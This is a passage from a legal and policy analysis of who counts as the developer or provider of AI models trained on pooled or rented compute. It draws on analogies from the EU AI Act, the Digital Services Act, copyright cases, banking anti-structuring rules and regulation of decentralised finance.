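Covenant-72B is close to this case, although its network paid the participants. Covenant AI chose the design, prepared the data, adjusted the training run while it was under way and published the weights. Training used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. If the release counts as a commercial activity on the EU market, the consortium example suggests that Covenant AI is the provider.

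Covenant AI seems a better candidate for developer than the participants. About 17 participants contributed at a time, so one that worked throughout performed roughly 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and it had no say in the release. The participants did perform the training, though, and each held a full copy of the model. They could have continued without Covenant AI. The case for naming the company is even clearer for Pluralis-8B, because Pluralis admitted the machines and operated most of the capacity when the public snapshot was taken. But that model took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the general-purpose figure.

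The consortium is a better candidate for the developer if the hosts decide together what to train and when to release it. New York's phrase "acting in concert" would then fit too, because the hosts would share a plan as well as software.

A coordinator might also abandon the run, leaving one host to organise the others, finish the model and publish it. If the coordinator leaves when 60% of the planned compute is done, the host adds two-thirds of the compute already spent, well above the one-third threshold. If the coordinator leaves at 80%, the host adds only a quarter. The host should be the provider under the ordinary definition in both cases, because it directed the last stage and placed the model on the market. The one-third rule concerns changes to another provider's model, and the coordinator never released one.

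#### A token-governed network with no company

In a hypothetical network, token holders decide by vote, with one vote per token. An anonymous member proposes a model and a dataset, the token holders approve the plan, and the network's software assigns the work, pays the hosts and finally publishes the weights under the network's name.

The network itself may be the provider. The Act's definition includes any "other body", not only companies, and the Commission accepts that a "collaborative" can be a provider. The network had the model developed, and the model carries its name. But "other body" follows "public authority" and "agency" in the definition, which suggests an organisation with members and some way of acting together. Strangers who hold the same token may not qualify. The Commission would also need somebody to respond to its requests and pay its fines.

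The member who proposed the run is another candidate, especially if that member also wrote the training code and adjusted the run along the way, which would make them a coordinator in practice. But if anyone can propose a run and the vote decides, the proposer is more like someone who puts a motion to a meeting. Token holders who voted yes took part in the decision, but holding each of them responsible for a safety assessment would be impractical. American courts have faced a similar problem with token-governed financial networks.

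In the United States, developer status would depend on who "initiated the training". The proposer and the voters together fit New York's group definition fairly well, since they agreed on a common plan. California's law is more open to dispute because it does not define "person".

Small facts about control could settle who the coordinator is. A foundation may hold the network's funds or own its trademark, or a few programmers may have the keys needed to change its software. Covenant AI's accusations against Bittensor's co-founder illustrate the kind of evidence a regulator would look for, though nobody had independently confirmed them. A single person who can stop the payments or block the release is a better candidate for coordinator than the token holders.

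### Could supplying capacity ever amount to developing?

Supplying chips does not seem to be enough to make a company the developer under any of these definitions, even if it supplies every chip for a run, unless it also makes decisions about the run. A company that directs the run is the developer even if it owns no chips.

Peer-to-peer hosts are the best candidates for an exception, but it makes more sense to read the definitions as covering the people who have the knowledge and control that the duties require. A host installed the training program, knows that the purpose is to build a model, and may earn a reward for improving it, so it takes part more actively than a cloud provider whose customer does not explain what it is running. But treating such hosts as developers would give one model hundreds of developers. Few of them could describe the training data in full or assess the model's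 risks, and none could withdraw it from the market.

A supplier can still become a developer by taking on other roles. Supplying free chips doesn't make a cloud provider a developer, but it might become one if, in return, it gets a say over the training data and the right to release the model under its own name.

In the Commission's guidelines, only the one-third rule makes a party's status as a provider depend on how much compute it contributed, and the result is odd. A host that supplies 4 × 10^23 FLOP of a coordinator's 10^24 FLOP run has contributed 40% of the compute but is not a provider. If the host instead downloads a finished model that took 10^24 FLOP, trains it for another 4 × 10^23 FLOP and releases the new version, it becomes a provider. The host contributes the same amount of compute in both cases, but it is a provider in the second because it decides how to change the model.

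### Weights that nobody has plainly placed on the market

A pooled training run can produce weights that anyone can download, with no obvious person who released them. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, but the Act also requires a commercial activity. The guidelines refer to the Commission's "Blue Guide" on product rules, under which occasional supply by hobbyists is generally not commercial. Volunteers who publish a model for fun could therefore argue that the Act does not apply to them. The argument is weaker if the network pays contributors in a tradable token, because publishing a good model may raise the token's price.

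The Act also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. This would cover a run that only tested whether a network worked, as long as the group kept the result private. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a public demonstration on a website can count as an AI system. A research group that adds a chat page for its model may therefore lose the exclusion if the page is also part of a commercial activity.

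The definition is harder to apply to a leak. If every host in a network has a full copy of a half-trained model, one of them could publish it against the coordinator's wishes. Read strictly, the definition covers neither the coordinator, which developed the model but did not release it, nor the host, which released it but arguably did not develop it.

A company that later builds a product on the weights may become responsible instead. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, a company that puts the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. A French firm that built a chatbot on such a model would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen and, if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, assess the systemic risks. The guidelines do not apply this rule to models whose developer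 nobody can identify, though the Commission might extend it to them.

An open licence does not solve these problems. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that models covered by the open-source exemption still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The summary may be hard to write for a network that trains on text from many contributors, unless its software records who supplied what. The exemption does not apply above 10^25 FLOP.

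Many community licences would also fail the Commission's conditions. A licence cannot limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require a separate agreement once a product has many users, though reasonable safety restrictions are acceptable. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, so a network that splits the model across hosts and sells access to the whole can't use the exemption. Because no host in such a network has all the weights, control over them is a poor guide to who the provider is.

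A model can sometimes qualify for the exemption even when users pay in tokens. If users can download the model freely, paying tokens to run it on the network's machines is optional, and the Commission would probably not object. If paying the network is the only way to access the model, the model loses the exemption. The Commission also considers a model monetized if the only site that hosts it carries advertising, and usually if the provider collects personal data in exchange for access.

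The exemption also frees providers of qualifying open models from appointing an authorised representative in the EU, which providers outside the EU normally have to do before they release a model. A representative gives the Commission somebody to contact, which might be especially useful when the provider is a decentralised network. A network with no office and no named members could publish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP under an open licence without appointing anyone, and the Commission might then not know whom to ask for the copyright policy and the data summary.

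## How do internet and marketplace laws treat intermediaries?

When a regulator cannot find a model's developer, it may turn to whoever supplied the machines. Lawmakers and courts have turned to internet intermediaries in the same way for decades. People who sell counterfeit shoes or share pirated films are often anonymous or abroad, while the company that carried the listing or file has an office and a bank account. To decide when that company is responsible for what its users do, they have looked at the kind of service it provides, how much it controls, what it knows and how much business it handles.

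### The ladder in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sorts online intermediaries by what they do with their users' information. The table draws on the text from the Council of the European Union.

| Rung | What the service does | Examples | When it is exempt from liability for users' illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Transmits information or gives access to a network | Wireless access points, virtual private networks | It did not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or choose or change the information |
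| Hosting | Stores information at a user's request | Web hosting, cloud computing | It did not know of the illegal content, or acted quickly once it did |
| Online platform | Stores information and spreads it to the public | Social networks, online marketplaces | As for hosting |

Between conduit and hosting comes caching, in which a service such as a content delivery network keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission.

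The exemptions only protect an intermediary from liability that some other law creates. An intermediary loses its exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or if it deliberately helps a user break the law. Hiding users' identities does not count as such help on its own, so a compute marketplace would not lose its exemption just because anonymous customers paid it in tokens. An intermediary can also run voluntary checks without losing its exemption. A cloud provider could use software that looks for undeclared training, for example, although it would then have to act on anything illegal it found.

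*The DSA's Scope Briefly Explained* (Husovec, 2023) explains that other duties depend on the type of service and the size of the company. An internet access provider has very few. Every hosting company must accept notices about illegal content, and a mid-sized one must also publish a yearly report. A mid-sized online platform must follow many more rules, including some on advertising and page design. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks it creates.

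Article 8 rules out any general duty on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still order an intermediary to act against a specific item. They can also order it to hand over information about a particular user, but only what it already collects to run its service.

### Where does renting out processors fit?

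The Act's preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, as does *Who does the DSA apply to?* from Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. But the Act defines hosting as storing information, and a customer who rents 3,300 H100s is mainly paying for computation. The cloud provider is a host for the data, code and saved models it stores for the customer. Training a model is neither transmission nor storage, and none of the definitions clearly covers it.

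A compute marketplace would be an online platform for its listings, because it shows providers' offers to the public, but at most a hosting service for its customers' jobs, which it does not publish. Anyone can report an illegal listing, but an offer of eight H100s at $2 an hour is lawful whatever a customer trains on them, and the public cannot see the job. A system that depends on notices from the public would therefore catch very little illegal use.

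Article 8's ban on general monitoring probably would not stop a law that made providers report chip-hours, since those are the provider's own billing records. A national duty to examine every job for signs of unreported training would come much closer to violating the ban. The EU could write an exception into a later regulation, but inspecting jobs would still not reveal the offence, because training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is legal in the EU and the developer breaks the law by failing to notify the Commission.

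Article 2(5) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that the Act "shall not affect" the DSA's liability provisions for intermediaries, which include the hosting exemption and the ban on general monitoring obligations. If a developer kept a model that breached the AI Act on rented storage, and some law made the cloud provider liable for storing it, the provider would still be exempt until it learned of the breach. The exemption covers only information that users supply, so it would not protect a cloud company from liability for models it develops itself.

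### Identifying the traders

Article 30 of the DSA comes closest to a know-your-customer duty. It applies to platforms on which consumers can buy from traders, except those run by small firms. Before a trader can offer anything, the platform must obtain its name, contact details, identity document, payment account, any trade-register number and a promise to sell only lawful goods or services. The platform must use its "best efforts" to check this information against free official databases or by asking for supporting documents. If it has reason to think any of the information is wrong and the trader doesn't correct it, the platform must suspend the trader. It must delete the information six months after its contract with the trader ends.

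A compute marketplace with consumers among its customers would have to identify its hosts in this way. Article 30 would not cover one that rented only to companies, because a consumer is a person acting outside their trade or profession. The main problem with the comparison is that Article 30 requires platforms to identify sellers, while a compute-threshold regulator wants to know the buyer. If a developer rented 810 H100s from about 100 hosts, the platform would hold files on the hosts but might have only a payment record for the developer.

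A lawmaker could apply the duty to customers instead. The six-month limit on keeping records would then be a weakness, because a developer may release a model long after it stops renting the chips. The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to keep records for two years.

### Control over the service

Some platforms organise a service so closely that courts treat them as providing it. In 2014 a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber, whose drivers had no taxi licences. Uber argued that it only connected drivers with passengers, which would have made it an "information society service", a category that EU law protects from many national restrictions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) disagreed and classed Uber's service as a transport service, which each country may license. It found that Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions under which the drivers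 worked.

France later prosecuted Airbnb for acting as an estate agent without a licence. This time the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the platform. In its *Judgment in Case C-390/18* (2019), the Court considered Airbnb's payment services, insurance and rent-estimating tool merely ancillary.

| | Uber | Airbnb | Compute marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the two sides do business without it? | No | Yes, through several older channels | Data-centre firms, yes; owners of a few spare machines, probably not |
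| Who sets the price? | Uber, at least the maximum | The hosts | The hosts on Vast.ai in 2025 |
| Who takes the payment? | Uber, which passes on part | Airbnb offers to | Usually the platform |
| Who selects and excludes suppliers? | Uber | No decisive influence by Airbnb | Varies |

On these factors, a marketplace where hosts set their own prices looks more like Airbnb. A platform that set the hourly rate, chose the machines and moved jobs between them would look more like Uber, and a court might decide that the platform itself supplied the computing.

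But the Uber decision would change little for computing. Uber lost its protection because the underlying service was a car journey. Providers already rent out processors at a distance and by electronic means, so a platform that supplied the computing itself would probably still provide an information society service.

The other problem is that these rulings concern control over suppliers. Uber decided how its drivers worked, and a compute platform may decide how its hosts work, but the customer decides what to train. The DSA's control test has the same limit. A trader acts under a platform's control if, for example, the platform sets the trader's prices, and the platform loses its exemption for that trader's conduct. A marketplace that set its hosts' prices might therefore be liable if a host advertised chips the host didn't own, but it would have no more responsibility for a customer's unreported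 training run.

### Joint control of personal data

EU data-protection law assigns responsibility according to who controls a particular activity, and several parties can share that control. The main duties of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fall on the "controller", who determines why and how personal data are processed. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller, with its preachers, of the notes they took on doorsteps, whether or not the community had access to the notes. In the *Fashion ID* case of 2019, it held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

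*Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, applied this reasoning to a marketplace. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian site that falsely claimed a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but another reversed the award, finding that Russmedia was only a host.

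In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the marketplace operator Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement. A marketplace operator must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Otherwise it must refuse the advertisement, unless another exception applies. It must also take measures against copying. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption, which at the time was in the DSA's predecessor.

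Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains why Russmedia was more than a passive carrier of users' advertisements. Its terms of use let it copy, modify and pass on the advertisements for its own commercial purposes. It also allowed users to advertise anonymously and set the parameters for spreading their advertisements. It is unclear how many of these facts a court would need to find, or whether narrower terms of use would have protected the company. Woods also finds a tension between the ruling and the ban on general monitoring, since a site may have to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones. The Court held that this was not general monitoring but did not explain why.

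The ruling suggests that a compute marketplace would be pursuing its own purposes in the training if its contract let it reuse customers' data or models for its own ends, but not if it only rented out machines. Joint control would also suit pooled training, because it doesn't require the parties to decide together or to share responsibility equally. The organiser of a run might be responsible without holding all the weights, just as the religious community was responsible without holding the notes.

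Data-protection law already applies to a training run if the data includes personal information. A company that processes such data on a controller's instructions is a "processor", and the GDPR requires a contract with it. A customer that spread personal data over 100 unknown hosts would struggle to meet that requirement, regardless of the size of the training run.

The comparison with Russmedia fails because an operator can read an advertisement before it appears, when the harmful words are already there. A marketplace that inspected a computing job at the outset would see a program that could run for a day or for 90 days, and reading the code would break the confidentiality its customers expect. Whether the job crosses the threshold depends on its total computation, which can't be measured until most of the work is done.

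### Knowledge and inducement in file sharing

Copyright owners have tried for four decades to hold technology companies liable for what users copy. In *Sony* (1984), a case about video recorders, the US Supreme Court held that a seller was not liable if its product was capable of substantial lawful uses. In *Grokster* (2005), the Court held a company liable for distributing software that let users exchange files directly between their computers. The software also had lawful uses, but the company had taken active steps to encourage infringement, such as marketing itself to former users of Napster, an earlier service known for pirated music.

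In *Stichting Brein v Ziggo* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Pirate Bay's operators were themselves engaged in "communication to the public" of films and music, which needs the copyright owner's permission. The case arose because a Dutch anti-piracy foundation wanted internet providers to block the site. Although users kept the files and sent them to one another, so that none of the works were on the operators' servers, the operators had indexed the files, provided a search engine, sorted the works into categories and removed faulty entries. They also knew that much of the material was pirated.

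In March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court limited when knowledge of users' copyright infringement can make a service provider liable. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet access provider, for continuing to serve subscribers whom they had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports more than 160,000 such notices. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. All nine justices voted to overturn the finding of liability.

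Seven Supreme Court justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) reports that the other two justices, Sotomayor and Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had closed off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, without explaining why. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the opinion seems to reject the older test of knowledge plus a material contribution.

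If courts treated compute like internet access, a warning alone would not make an American marketplace liable for a customer's unlawful training run. Graphics chips have many lawful uses, but a platform that advertised itself as the place to train above 10^26 operations without telling the regulator would be closer to Grokster. An EU host that received a warning would be at greater risk, because a sufficiently precise notice about illegal content gives it the knowledge that ends its exemption from liability.

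In *Cox*, a copyright case, the majority observed that Congress is usually explicit when it wants to impose secondary liability. The export rule of November 2026 is similarly explicit about what chip suppliers must know. Courts are less likely to read such a duty into a law that mentions only developers.

A second copyright doctrine, vicarious liability, might fit a marketplace better. It applies to a defendant that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if the defendant doesn't know about the infringement. An appeal court found Cox not vicariously liable because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A compute marketplace typically earns more when a customer uses more chip-hours, so it earns more from a run above a threshold than from one below it. The platform could answer that it earns the same from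 a lawful customer of the same size.

In the file-sharing cases, copyright owners could find infringements themselves because the networks were open. An owner's agent could join one and record the internet addresses of people offering a song. Outsiders cannot do this with a training run on rented machines, and the first public sign of one may be the finished model. Pooled runs are an exception, because Pluralis and Covenant AI both did part of their work in public. Pooled networks may therefore be the easiest to watch, even though they have the fewest people to hold responsible.

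### Counting sales under the INFORM Consumers Act

The American INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, makes online marketplaces verify any seller of new consumer products who reaches 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months, regardless of the marketplace's control or knowledge. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act alongside the states, the marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank details, tax number and contact information, and another ten to verify them. If a seller has more than $20,000 in annual revenue, buyers must be able to see who the seller is and how to contact them. If a seller doesn't provide the required information within ten days of a warning, the marketplace must suspend the seller's sales.

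Violations of the INFORM Consumers Act can bring penalties of up to $50,120 each. In September 2025, Temu's parent company agreed to pay $2 million in the FTC's first case under the Act, according to Thrift (2026), *The FTC's First INFORM Consumers Act Penalty*. That is the maximum penalty for about 40 violations.

The Act doesn't cover rented computing, because a consumer product has to be a tangible object for personal or household use. But its thresholds show what a similar rule for customers of a compute marketplace might cover. As before, the table assumes H100s at 40% of peak, rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

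| Spending on one platform in a year | H100-hours | Training compute | Share of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,700–3,300 | 2.4–4.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 2–5% |
| $20,000 | 6,700–13,300 | 0.9–1.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 9–19% |
| $105,000–211,000 | 70,000 | 10^23 FLOP | 100% |

A $5,000 threshold would be very low for this purpose. A student who rented one H100 for 90 days would pay between $3,200 and $6,500, and so could cross it. But such a low threshold also makes it difficult to split a run. INFORM counts sales on each marketplace separately, so a customer can stay under the threshold by using several. At the lowest price, however, they would need 22 platforms to reach 10^23 FLOP and more than 2,100 to reach 10^25. Under the export rule, which has a far higher threshold, four clouds would be enough.

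Two of INFORM's rules would work badly for computing. The check applies only to sellers who meet both the sales count and the revenue figure, so a customer who spent $20 million on a single rental would escape it unless each hourly charge counted as a separate purchase. The deadlines are also too long for a large run. A customer with 3,300 H100s would cross the $5,000 revenue threshold within about an hour and could perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the 20 days the platform had to collect and verify the customer's details.

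INFORM also counts only sales for which the marketplace processes the payment, directly or through a payment company. A customer's private payments to hosts would not count toward the total. In a peer-to-peer network that pays through a public ledger, anyone could add up the payments to each key but might not be able to identify the key's owner.

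## How have financial regulators treated decentralised networks?

Egan and Heim borrowed their customer checks for cloud providers from banking. Bank regulators have long dealt with people who hide a large sum by splitting it into small ones, and splitting is also the easiest way to hide a training run from suppliers. More recently, these regulators have had to deal with financial networks that have no bank or company acting as an intermediary.

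### Counting cash at a bank

US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, even if they know the customer well and suspect nothing. FinCEN received about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Because all the reports go to FinCEN, it can compare one person's transactions at several banks.

An aggregation rule stops the simplest form of evasion, which is splitting a large cash transaction into smaller ones. According to eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches, and it counts cash paid in separately from cash paid out.

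FinCEN's 2003 ruling *Currency Transaction Reporting* concerned a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. FinCEN decided that the company had to file a currency transaction report because only it knew the total. A compute marketplace is in a similar position when a developer rents 400 H100s from each of two hosts. However, the financial regulations define a financial institution to include its agents, whereas no compute law treats independent hosts as part of a platform.

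The one-day window would not suit computing. At $3 per chip per hour, a customer who rents 130 H100s spends $9,360 a day and would never reach $10,000 in one day. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, those chips perform about 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the European Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. A rule for training runs would have to add up months of use.

Banks also have to know whose transactions they are adding up. Since 2018 they have had to identify the beneficial owners of any company that opens an account. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to do the same for their largest customers. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a proposal of 17 November that would let banks get this information from third parties if the customer certifies it. Cloud providers might welcome a similar arrangement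 if several of them had to check the same company.

### The ban on splitting

A bank adds up only the transactions it knows about, so a customer could avoid a report by taking $9,000 to each of three banks. In 1986 Congress made this kind of splitting an offence, known as structuring. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*, also forbids helping someone else do it. Researchers who write about "compute structuring" took the word from this offence.

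Structuring can involve any amount and be spread over several banks and days, as long as the purpose is to avoid the report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should look into it but shouldn't assume an offence, because the customer may have had that much cash to deposit on both days.

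The need to prove purpose has made structuring harder to prosecute, and it has not always protected people who had ordinary reasons for small transactions. In *Ratzlaf* (1994), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was a crime. Congress removed that requirement within months. The government then seized money from small businesses that had made small deposits for ordinary reasons, and the Treasury's tax inspector general found in 2017 that most of the seizures it sampled involved legally earned money.

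A ban on splitting training runs would catch more innocent people than the ban on splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting, unless it had an equally strict test of purpose. Developers often use several suppliers because no single one has enough free chips, so a split run is weaker evidence of evasion than a series of $9,900 deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

A ban on splitting transactions to stay under a threshold would do less under some laws than under others. Only the bank has to report a large cash transaction, so a customer who splits the cash defeats the rule completely. Under the EU and American training thresholds, a developer must count the whole training run wherever it took place, so splitting the run hides the total without changing the developer's duties. Splitting matters more under the export rule of November 2026, which has no way to add up rentals from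 unconnected suppliers. US export regulations generally prohibit acting with intent to evade them, which might cover a Chinese company that spread its rentals over several clouds to avoid the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security would still have to prove that intent, probably against a company with no presence in the United States.

### Banks can compare notes

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks voluntarily share information with one another about customers they suspect. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes it as a safe harbour that protects registered institutions from liability for sharing information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity. In June 2026 the US Treasury made clear that banks could also share information about suspected fraud. Its examples of what they can share include internet addresses, several accounts with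 similar identifying details, and logins from places far apart. Cloud providers would need much the same data to work out that three accounts on three clouds belong to one developer.

Cloud providers have no equivalent protection. That is why Egan and Heim wanted the government to explain what antitrust law allows.

| Banking rule | Who has to act | Nearest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Report cash above $10,000 | The bank | None in force; the 2024 US proposal would have required reports on some foreign customers |
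| Add up one customer's transactions | The bank, for those it knows about | Developers add up their own training compute; the export rule adds capacity at linked data centres |
| Do not split payments to avoid a report | The customer and anyone who helps | The general ban on evading export controls; no specific ban in the laws on developers |
| Share suspicions with other banks | Banks, voluntarily | None |

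The banking rules are not a settled model either. The $10,000 figure dates from the early 1970s, when it was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, so inflation has steadily extended the rule to transactions that are smaller in real terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September that the administration was moving toward relaxing the reporting requirements, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). In the same month, however, FinCEN renewed an order requiring money-transfer and cheque-cashing firms in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). Such orders last at most 180 days and let FinCEN lower a threshold where it sees a particular risk without changing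 it for everyone.

### Who controls the money?

All of these duties need an institution to carry them out. In cryptocurrency, people can hold and exchange money using only software, so regulators have had to decide which of the people involved with that software count as the institution.

FinCEN (2019) applied its existing rules to common cryptocurrency business models, mainly by asking whether someone accepts customers' money and passes it on. Anyone who does is a "money transmitter" and must register, check customers and file reports. This includes a company that holds its customers' coins, but not one that only supplies a wallet program, because the customers keep the cryptographic keys and move the coins themselves.

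Some wallet services fall between the two because a payment needs two keys, one held by the customer and one by the provider. The provider can refuse to approve a payment but cannot make one alone. JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory* reports that such a provider is not a money transmitter if it does nothing more, since it lacks "total independent control" over the value.

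FinCEN also said that people who offer a "mixing" service, which hides where coins came from, are money transmitters, but people who only publish mixing software are not. It did not exempt automated services. If a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) accepts and transmits money, the program's owners or operators can have a money transmitter's duties.

Applied to computing, FinCEN's test would exempt someone who wrote and published training software, but cover a platform that accepted and ran customers' jobs. It would fit hosts poorly, because a host has complete control over its own chips but none over the customer's project, whereas a bank controls the customer's money, which is what the regulator cares about.

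### The test of "control or sufficient influence"

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses a broader test. It treats a person as responsible for a service run by programs on a blockchain if they have "control or sufficient influence" over it, even if they do not hold customers' money. Countries may also consider whether someone profits from the service or can change its settings.

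FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) lists other signs of control, including concentrated voting tokens, special administrative powers and influence over upgrades. The report's three categories of services fit pooled training runs fairly well.

| Who is in control? | Do the FATF standards apply? | Nearest pooled training run |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people | Yes | Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B |
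| Somebody, but authorities cannot readily identify them | Yes; where they can't be enforced, authorities treat the service as uncontrolled | A run with an anonymous coordinator who can change the software |
| Nobody | No | A token-governed network in which no member has special powers |

FATF applies its standards to people rather than software. It generally leaves out those who keep the underlying blockchain running, unless they also provide a financial service. Its standards can cover someone who runs a website through which customers reach an automated service, if that person actively helps to provide the service. By analogy, most hosts of computing capacity would be part of the infrastructure, and the operator of the page where customers submit training jobs would be a likelier target for regulation.

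FATF found that many services that call themselves decentralised still have somebody in charge. FATF (2026) gives the examples of SafeMoon and Forsage, whose organisers secretly kept control of key functions and used that control to take investors' money. Regulators therefore shouldn't treat a network's description of itself as evidence that it is decentralised.

Few countries have used the test in routine supervision, partly because authorities find it hard to decide who controls a service. Of the 142 countries that answered FATF's survey, 26 had assessed the risks of decentralised finance, four had licensing or registration rules for it, and two had licensed or registered such a service. According to 21 Analytics, only one country reported taking enforcement action. FATF's report states that 132 of the 142 had not identified any service to which the standards apply, but its press release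 states that 132 of 143 had not implemented the standards for such services. These claims differ, since a country might have rules but find no service to apply them to.

Where nobody controls a service, FATF relies on the regulated firms that deal with it. An exchange that deals with an uncontrolled network should assess the risk and check the users, or avoid the network if it can't meet the standards. FATF warns that this approach will work less well if people can spend cryptocurrency without converting it into ordinary money.

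The EU excludes uncontrolled services more explicitly. Recital 22 of its 2023 crypto-asset regulation, MiCA, places services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" outside the regulation. If only part of a service is decentralised, the people who provide or control it are still covered. No article of MiCA defines "fully decentralised", and a recital explains a law without creating rules. To qualify for the exclusion, a network therefore has to show that it has no intermediary at all, which would be difficult for any pooled training run so far.

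### Can token holders be responsible?

American courts have had to decide who is legally responsible for a network run by token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, brought an early case against the network behind a margin-trading service. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner had run the service through a company, bZeroX. In 2021 they transferred control to token holders, who voted as a "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO), later called Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the CFTC alleged that the service lacked the necessary registration and did not check its customers. The company and its founders settled for $250,000.

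Ooki DAO had no office, so the judge let the CFTC deliver the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In December 2022 he held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

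That judgment stands, but it is a limited precedent because no one argued the other side at the end. The CFTC counted as members the holders who had voted with their tokens. Under that test, a holder who voted once on a minor matter would be a member, but one who held a million tokens and never voted would not. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would punish people for voting and so discourage them from doing it. Her objection applies equally to a network that votes on training runs.

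Another court considered the liability of large investors on a different basis. Lido lets people pool their ether, a cryptocurrency, to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money, and sued on the ground that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 a federal judge in California held that he could proceed against Lido DAO as a general partnership. The judge also let him proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because he had plausibly alleged that they took part in running the DAO. The judge dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint contained too little about its role.

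The Lido ruling matters more to investors than the Ooki one, because general partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts. The court decided only that the allegations were enough for the case to continue, and there does not appear to have been a judgment on the merits. The ruling's distinction between active and passive investors would be useful for a pooled training run, where a fund that helped choose the model and its data looks like a partner, unlike someone who bought tokens on an exchange.

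A network can avoid some of this by adopting a legal form. Since 2024 Wyoming has let groups of at least 100 members form a decentralised non-profit association, which can be sued in its own name and generally protects its members from its debts. A regulator would then have a legal entity to contact, but only if the network's members chose to form one.

### Tornado Cash

The Tornado Cash cases concern both the software and its developers. Tornado Cash is a mixing service on Ethereum. Users deposit coins in a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change or stop its main programs, which made them "immutable".

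In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the court held that Tornado Cash's immutable programs were not property, since no one could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025. The next month a district court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

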